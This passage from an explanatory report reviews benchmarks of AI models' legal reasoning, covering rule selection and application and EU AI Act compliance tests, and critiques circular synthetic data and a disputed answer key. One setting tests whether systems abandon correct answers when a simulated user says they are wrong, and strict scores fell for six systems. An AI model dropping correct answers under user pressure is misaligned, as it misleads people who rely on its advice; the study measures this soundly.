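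Yu and colleagues also found that, across scenarios, average answer scores correlated more strongly with precision (0.66) than with recall (0.20), which suggests that correct application matters more than complete selection. The comparison favours precision, though, because the same judge decides whether a model applied a rule correctly and marks the whole answer, while recall is a simple count of rule numbers.

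The average score also fell as the longest chain of reasoning grew, from 68 with two steps to 40 with three and 31 with four.

### Three failures

In one scenario, several rules determined the state of a plan, and rule 117 combined their results to impose specific duties to pay premiums and provide corrective funding. The model applied several of the rules about the plan's state but never cited rule 117, so it described the duties as pending when the rules had settled them. Such a rule is probably easy to miss because it depends on the conclusions of other rules, and little in the story resembles its wording.

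In another case, the model found the right rule and read its exception the wrong way round. Unpaid fees earn interest unless there is an effective written agreement to hold off on collecting them. The scenario contained only an email promising to draft one. The correct reasoning is short:

- The fees are unpaid, so interest is due unless the exception applies.
- The exception needs a written agreement, and there isn't one.
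- Interest is therefore due.

The model noticed that there was no agreement but concluded from this that no interest was due. GPT-4 made a similar mistake on SARA's question about the exemption for a spouse. A test with one supplied rule can detect this kind of failure.

It can't detect the last kind, in which a model reaches a correct conclusion and then doesn't use it. Under rule 83, a corrected disclosure blocked notification or escalation. That should have affected how the model analyzed two later rules, rule 54 on documenting an invention and rule 68 on amendments. The model listed the disclosure as resolved but then considered the later rules separately. Each part of its answer looked plausible, but the overall result was wrong.

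All three kinds of failure were common. Of the 1,056 answers, 72% missed at least one necessary rule, 70% failed the criterion on exceptions and conflicts, and 87% failed at least one criterion on breaking down the problem or linking the steps.

### Whether these tests resemble ordinary law

A lawyer could object that the Bluebook study tests details such as small capitals, which don't affect anyone's rights, and that RuleWeaver combines rules no legislature would put in the same code, such as a ban on entering Rome and a rule about manufacturing. The first objection has some merit. The Bluebook study argues that citation is a favourable test for models because the rules are public, explicit and leave little to judgment, and infers that AI systems which reliably follow the law may be further away than their advocates hope. But most law doesn't require a perfect string of characters, and GPT-5.6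 Sol's score from memory rises from 42% to 67% when typeface doesn't count. The Kentucky error is closer to ordinary legal work, because the right answer depends on an exception tied to a date.

Selecting the relevant rules could be harder in RuleWeaver than in a statute, because its pool of rules lacks the headings, definitions and cross-references that guide a statute's reader. It could also be easier, because a model can easily dismiss a rule about a fish tank in a dispute over a contract, while real rulebooks contain many provisions that look alike.

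*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test with real rules, found that models can find it very difficult to select the rules a problem needs. It used the rules on trades between teams in the NBA, the American basketball league. People who knew the rules wrote 216 problems and marked which of 54 rules each problem needed. OpenAI's o1-preview used 50% of the necessary rules in the easiest problems and 42% in the hardest. GPT-4o used 45% and 29%. Both models are now old, but because the rules were real, their difficulty in choosing among similar rules did not come from artificial wording.

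Choosing the necessary rules was much easier on RuleArena's tax problems, where they follow a clear procedure. On the easiest problems, Llama 3.1 70B used 99% of the necessary rules and applied 83% of them correctly. It still got only 1% of the final answers right, because one mistake makes the total wrong.

DeonticBench, the source of the hard tax cases in the previous section, also has 78 hard yes-or-no questions on state housing law. The prompt includes the relevant statute, which averages only 588 tokens, yet models that answered directly scored between 17 and 32 out of 100, worse than chance. Models can therefore fail on real statutes even when they don't have to search a long text. These scores don't show how well models know housing law in general, because Dou and colleagues selected the questions for their difficulty.

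Their results on airline baggage fees, which use RuleArena's rules, suggest that combining rules can be the hardest step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 6% of 80 hard cases right, both when it answered directly and when it wrote a program to calculate the fee. With examples of such programs in the prompt, it got 86% right. Because the airline's rules are the same in every case, the examples already showed how to combine them, and the model mainly had to adapt the program to a new passenger and their bags.

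## One law tested at every level: the EU AI Act

Scores on different laws are hard to compare, because a lower score may only mean that the law is harder. The European Union's AI Act helps because researchers have tested models on its definitions, classification of AI systems and detailed requirements. In the largest set of expert questions, AI systems failed 31% of the hard questions and 17% of the easy ones under strict scoring. Most of that gap seems to come from the number of points an answer needed. The question with the most failures also has a doubtful answer key.

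The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to how dangerous their use is. Article 5 bans a few practices, such as manipulating people with subliminal techniques. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including hiring, credit scoring and gas supply, that normally make a system "high-risk". AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I can also be high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must manage its risks, check its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use such a system, called deployers, also have duties. Chatbots and some other systems must be recognisable as AI, and most remaining systems face few specific requirements.

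### Rating a system's documentation

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, tested whether models judge compliance with the Act as legal experts do. The material is technical documentation, in which a provider describes how it built and tested a system. Companies rarely publish such documents, and experts charge a lot to write them, so the team had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, produce them in three steps:

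1. It invented AI systems for eight high-risk uses, such as job hiring and emergency dispatch.
2. It took one of five articles, on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, or accuracy and security, and planned whether and how the system would breach it.
3. It wrote an excerpt of documentation that followed the plan.

This produced 120 excerpts, a third steered towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, rated the excerpts. Three of them scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with the article, and the median score became the answer key. The key is therefore based on the experts' reading of the text, regardless of which outcome the model was steered towards.

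Ten models did the same task with the article and the documentation in the prompt. The table shows five of them. Its agreement column gives a weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts a four-point disagreement sixteen times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

| Model | Agreement with experts' median | Same score (%) | Higher than experts (%) | Lower than experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
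| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5 | 16.7 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5 | 42.5 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2 | 54.2 | 1.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores differed from the experts' by more than one point on only seven excerpts. The direction of the errors also matters. A company that relied on o3 mini would often get a verdict of compliance when the experts had doubts, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro was more often too strict.

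The experts agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651. Much of the disagreement came from two of them, one consistently harsh and the other lenient, and alpha rises to 0.786 without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.863 does not show that it is a better judge than the experts, because it is a different statistic from their 0.651 and a median of three scores is steadier than any single person's. The median also hides disputes. One excerpt about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s, so the reference score is 5, and a model that agreed with the expert who gave the 1 would be four points off.

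Marino and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without the text of the Act. Its agreement fell from 0.775 to 0.654, so the text helped, but most of the agreement remained. GPT-4o may have known the articles from its training. It may also have noticed problems that take little legal knowledge to spot, such as poor supervision of a system that nobody can switch off.

This is an application test, because the model compares facts with a rule. But the prompt names and supplies the rule, and every system in the dataset is high-risk, so the model never has to find the relevant article or decide whether the high-risk rules apply.

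### Scenarios written from the articles

Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues cover that earlier step in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026). They read Articles 5 and 6 themselves, drew flowcharts of the questions that decide a system's status, and turned the flowcharts into prompts. They then gave the relevant articles to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which wrote scenarios for four levels of risk. Each scenario gives the company's role, the system's type and purpose, its input data and its field. In one, a retailer's "subconscious influence engine" plays hidden audio that nudges shoppers towards products with high profit margins.

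The researchers tried out the 339 scenarios on a single system, in which Mistral Small 3.2 classified each scenario with the help of passages retrieved from the Act:

| Risk level in the key | Scenarios | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 86 | 89 | 87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 82 | 88 | 85 |
| Limited | 84 | 51 | 88 | 65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 97 | 29 | 45 |

Davvetas and colleagues take the first two rows as a sign that the Act draws clear boundaries there. However, the test is partly circular. A scenario counts as prohibited because a model was given Article 5 and asked to write a prohibited one. The tested system then retrieves the same article and can match the scenario to its wording. A "subconscious influence engine" that works without shoppers' awareness nearly paraphrases the ban on subliminal techniques, and a real company would be unlikely to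 describe its product that way. If the two models misread an article in the same way, the benchmark would score the mistake as correct. An F1 of 87% therefore shows mainly that two models agree about text derived from one article.

The benchmark's creators doubt some of its labels, such as the one for a system that manipulates social media content to influence how people vote, which could count as high-risk or as prohibited. They also accept that legal experts still need to validate the dataset. The lists of relevant articles need checking too. The list for the hidden audio system includes Article 27, which covers assessing how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, but no such assessment could make a banned system lawful.

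The weak scores at the bottom of the table have a different cause. The precision and recall imply that the system labelled about 145 of the 339 scenarios "limited", including most of the minimal-risk ones it missed. But neither "limited" nor "minimal" risk is a legal category in the Act, so Davvetas and colleagues had to construct the boundary. They based the limited category on Article 50, which covers transparency, and Article 10, which covers data. Article 10 is a requirement for high-risk systems, so it is a poor marker of limited risk. A model could know the Act well and still draw the boundary elsewhere.

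### regenold's 110 questions

Questions written by people avoid most of this circularity. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, report on a challenge that ran from May to August 2026 and compared eight AI systems on 110 open questions about the Act. The organiser was regenold, a German regulatory consultancy, which also paid for the research. One of the three wrote the questions and answers, with some suggestions from a small model, and another reviewed them. Each question has up to five required points, a list of articles that the answer should cite, and a difficulty rating from the person who wrote it. These are the published examples:

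| Difficulty | Question, in short | Required points | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | How does the Act define "risk"? | The combination of the probability and severity of harm | Article 3(2) |
| Medium | When does a general-purpose AI model have "systemic risk", and must all the conditions hold? | High-impact capabilities; a presumption of these above 10²⁵ operations of training compute; the Commission can also designate a model; either route is enough | Article 51 |
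| Hard | A contractor runs a region's gas supply for the local government. It adapts a vendor's AI system and puts it into service under its own brand. What should it read to classify the system and itself, and must it assess the impact on fundamental rights? | Article 6 and Annex III for the system; Article 25 for the contractor's role; the duties of both providers and deployers; no impact assessment | Articles 6(2), 16, 25(1), 26 and 27(1); Annex III, point 2 |

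The easy question tests recall, and the medium one requires understanding how two conditions relate. The hard one partly tests application. The contractor becomes a provider by putting its own brand on the system, and it is also a deployer because it uses the system. Its public service would normally suggest an impact assessment, but Article 27 makes an exception for critical infrastructure such as gas supply. However, most of the question is about which provisions to read, so the system being tested can earn three of the four points without stating whether the AI is high-risk.

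Many answers still left out some of the contractor's duties. The answer from Pharos Labs, the company with the best overall score, covered the duties of providers in Article 16 but not those of deployers in Article 26. This is an error of application, since the contractor would learn only half of its duties. Each system answered every question in two settings, and a model judge marked each answer three times. Across all the systems, 39 of the 48 resulting judgments on this point were failures.

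### Eight systems

Five of the systems were specialist assistants, four from companies and one from a university. The other three were general-purpose. Two were OpenAI's gpt-5.5, once with web search and once with simple retrieval, which placed five passages of the Act in its prompt. The third was an older model with built-in search, which the organisers did not name. No entrant saw the questions in advance.

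The table gives the results from the first setting, in which each question stood alone. The last two columns show how many of the expected references the systems found:

| System | Partial credit (%) | Strict (%) | Right article (%) | Right paragraph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 95.1 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 95.7 |
| gpt-5.5 with retrieval | 95.4 | 89.4 | 98.5 | 90.5 |
| Pharos Labs | 95.4 | 89.1 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
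| gpt-5.5 with web search | 94.4 | 89.1 | 99.1 | 89.7 |
| Antifragile AI | 89.7 | 81.2 | 92.4 | 70.8 |
| Anonymous company | 88.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 67.7 |
| Older model with search | 83.8 | 70.9 | 83.0 | 53.6 |
| Anonymous university lab | 71.5 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 66.0 |

Virgolin and colleagues emphasise that two specialist assistants, from Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI, beat all three general-purpose systems on the overall score, which combines eight measures, including brevity, speed and tone. On correctness alone, the top four systems scored almost the same. Their strict scores differ by about one question, which is worth 0.9 points. Pharos Labs came first overall largely because it cited few unnecessary articles. For someone who mainly wants a correct answer, gpt-5.5 with five retrieved passages was about as good as the best specialist products.

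In the second setting, each question followed a long sample conversation. After the system answered, the simulated user said the answer was probably wrong and asked the question again. The organisers expected this to make systems abandon good answers. Strict scores fell by up to 4.3 points for six systems, but rose by 5.8 points for the older model with search and by 4.6 for the anonymous company's system. The objection seems to have given systems with weak first answers a second chance.

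The strict score also has a gap, because the judge looks only for the required points. An answer that contains all of them passes even if it adds something false.

### From the article to the paragraph

Every system did worse at naming the right paragraph than the right article. The drop was 1.5 points for Pharos Labs, 8 for gpt-5.5 with retrieval and 29 for the older model. An article of the Act can contain a rule, its exceptions and several separate duties, so a reader sent to "Article 6" still has to work out which part decides the case.

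Some of the missing references are debatable, however. One question asks what the Act requires of AI systems that interact directly with people. The answer key lists Article 50(1), which covers exactly this, and Article 50(4), which is mainly about deepfakes. All 16 answers lacked at least one of the two. Another question asks whether an industrial robot's AI module needs its own conformity assessment and an entry in the EU's database of high-risk systems. The key lists Article 71, which sets up the database. Pharos Labs cited Article 49, which contains the duty to register and is arguably the better reference.

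Correct content and correct references were also only weakly correlated, at 0.18 across all the answers. A good answer can therefore come with a citation that doesn't support it, so the two need to be checked separately.

### Why longer answers fail more often

AI systems had a higher strict failure rate on questions rated hard (30.8%) than on those rated easy (16.6%), and the link between difficulty and strict failure was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The link was no longer significant after Virgolin and colleagues controlled for the number of required points (p = 0.33).

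Strict scoring, described in the first section, explains why. A system with the same 13% chance of missing each point fails 13% of questions with one point, 24% of those with two (1 − 0.87²) and 43% of those with four (1 − 0.87⁴).

The same calculation, with the actual averages for each level of difficulty, gives the fifth column of this table:

| Difficulty | Questions | Average required points | Points missed (%) | Strict failure if misses were independent (%) | Actual strict failure (%) |
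|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34 | 1.79 | 13.0 | 22 | 16.6 |
| Medium | 58 | 2.76 | 8.4 | 21 | 15.8 |
| Hard | 18 | 3.72 | 12.6 | 39 | 30.8 |

Systems missed individual points about equally often on easy and hard questions, yet they failed almost twice as many hard questions. Medium questions also have more points to get right than easy ones, so systems failed them about as often as easy questions despite missing a smaller share of the points. The actual failure rates are all lower than the calculated ones, probably because misses tend to occur together. An answer that misunderstands the question loses several points at once but counts as only one failed question.

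Application answers tend to have to cover more points than recall answers, so strict scoring can show a gap between the two skills where partial credit would show little or none.

The lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that difficulty has none, because a study with only 18 hard questions could easily miss a moderate one. The difficulty ratings are also one person's estimates, and they don't separate recall from application. Controlling for the number of points suggests that the individual steps in hard questions are not much harder, but having several parts is one of the things that makes a legal question hard. The contractor needs all four points, so an adviser who reliably gets three of them still gives incomplete advice.

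### "Not necessarily"

The question with the most failures asks whether an AI system is high-risk if it structures or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III. The answer key requires a clear "no" and explicitly rules out "not necessarily". Answers failed this requirement in 45 of 48 judgments. A similar question about systems that detect patterns in decisions has the same requirement and 43 failures.

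The European Commission's *Article 6* page contains the rule, which works in three steps:

1. A system for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk by default.
2. It escapes this status if it poses no significant risk of harm. Article 6(3) lists four ways to qualify: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in earlier decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment.
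3. It is always high-risk if it performs profiling of people, whatever its task.

A tool for recruiters is one example, since hiring is in Annex III. If it only copies dates and job titles from CVs into a table and removes duplicate applications, it performs a narrow procedural task and is not high-risk. If it also uses the CVs to estimate how reliable each applicant is, it is profiling people, because it processes personal data automatically to evaluate them. It is then high-risk under step 3. The question doesn't include enough detail to tell which kind of tool is meant.

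There is a reasonable case for the answer key. Recital 53 in the Act's preamble gives structuring data and detecting duplicates as examples of narrow procedural tasks. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also use structuring data as an example. One could argue that the question excludes a tool that estimates reliability, because such a tool does more than structure information. A plain answer is also more useful to the user than "not necessarily" on its own.

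But the question doesn't limit the system to structuring and deduplicating, and profiling is not the only complication. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat several AI components as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. A module that would be exempt on its own then loses the exemption. A preparatory function stays exempt only if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. By that standard, a tool that organises the evidence for an automated hiring decision could well be high-risk. (The guidelines are only a draft, but the exception for profiling is in the Act itself.)

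The answer key for the second question is even weaker. Article 6(3) exempts a system that detects patterns in decisions only if it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The key's flat "no" omits this condition, which is in the same sentence as the exemption.

"Not necessarily" is therefore the more accurate answer to both questions as worded. A better answer key would require two points, that such a system is normally not high-risk and that it becomes high-risk if it profiles people. This would still penalise hedging without a reason, while giving credit to answers that state the exception.

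Two details of the study make the answer key look worse. While writing the questions, Virgolin and colleagues had already noticed general-purpose models answering "not necessarily", and the key rules out those words. They acknowledge that these failures may partly reflect the question writer's preference. Their sample conversation, which every system received in the second setting, also includes a question about whether all Annex III systems are automatically high-risk. The sample answer is no, followed by the exception for profiling. A system that learned from this example to mention the exception had good reason to hedge.

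The check on the model judge would not have caught the problem. A human reviewer agreed with the judge on all 50 sampled decisions, but the judge was instructed to apply the required points and never to question them. The agreement therefore shows that the judge followed the answer key, but not that the key was right.

Together the two questions make up under 2% of the benchmark but about 9% of all strict failures. They could also affect the comparison by difficulty, but Virgolin and colleagues do not report how they rated them. If both were rated easy and had one required point each, leaving them out would lower the share of missed points on easy questions from 13% to about 8%. Hard questions would then have a higher share of missed points, at 12.6%, and the number of required points would explain less of the gap between easy and hard questions.

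### Amendments during the challenge

The answer key reflects the law as of 1 May 2026. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Testing continued until about the middle of August, so a system that searched the web in those last weeks could find the new law and give an answer that did not match the key.

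At least two of the ten questions with the most failures now need revision. One is whether the Act fully applies to high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, when many of the high-risk rules were due to start. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The other is when a provider of a high-risk system may use sensitive personal data to detect bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds Article 4a, which extends that permission to deployers and to other kinds of AI system. The regulation also bans AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, so older lists of prohibited practices are incomplete.

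The amendments leave the dispute over "not necessarily" unresolved. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change in the text, shows new paragraphs on safety components in Article 6 but no change to the wording of Article 6(3) or its exception for profiling.
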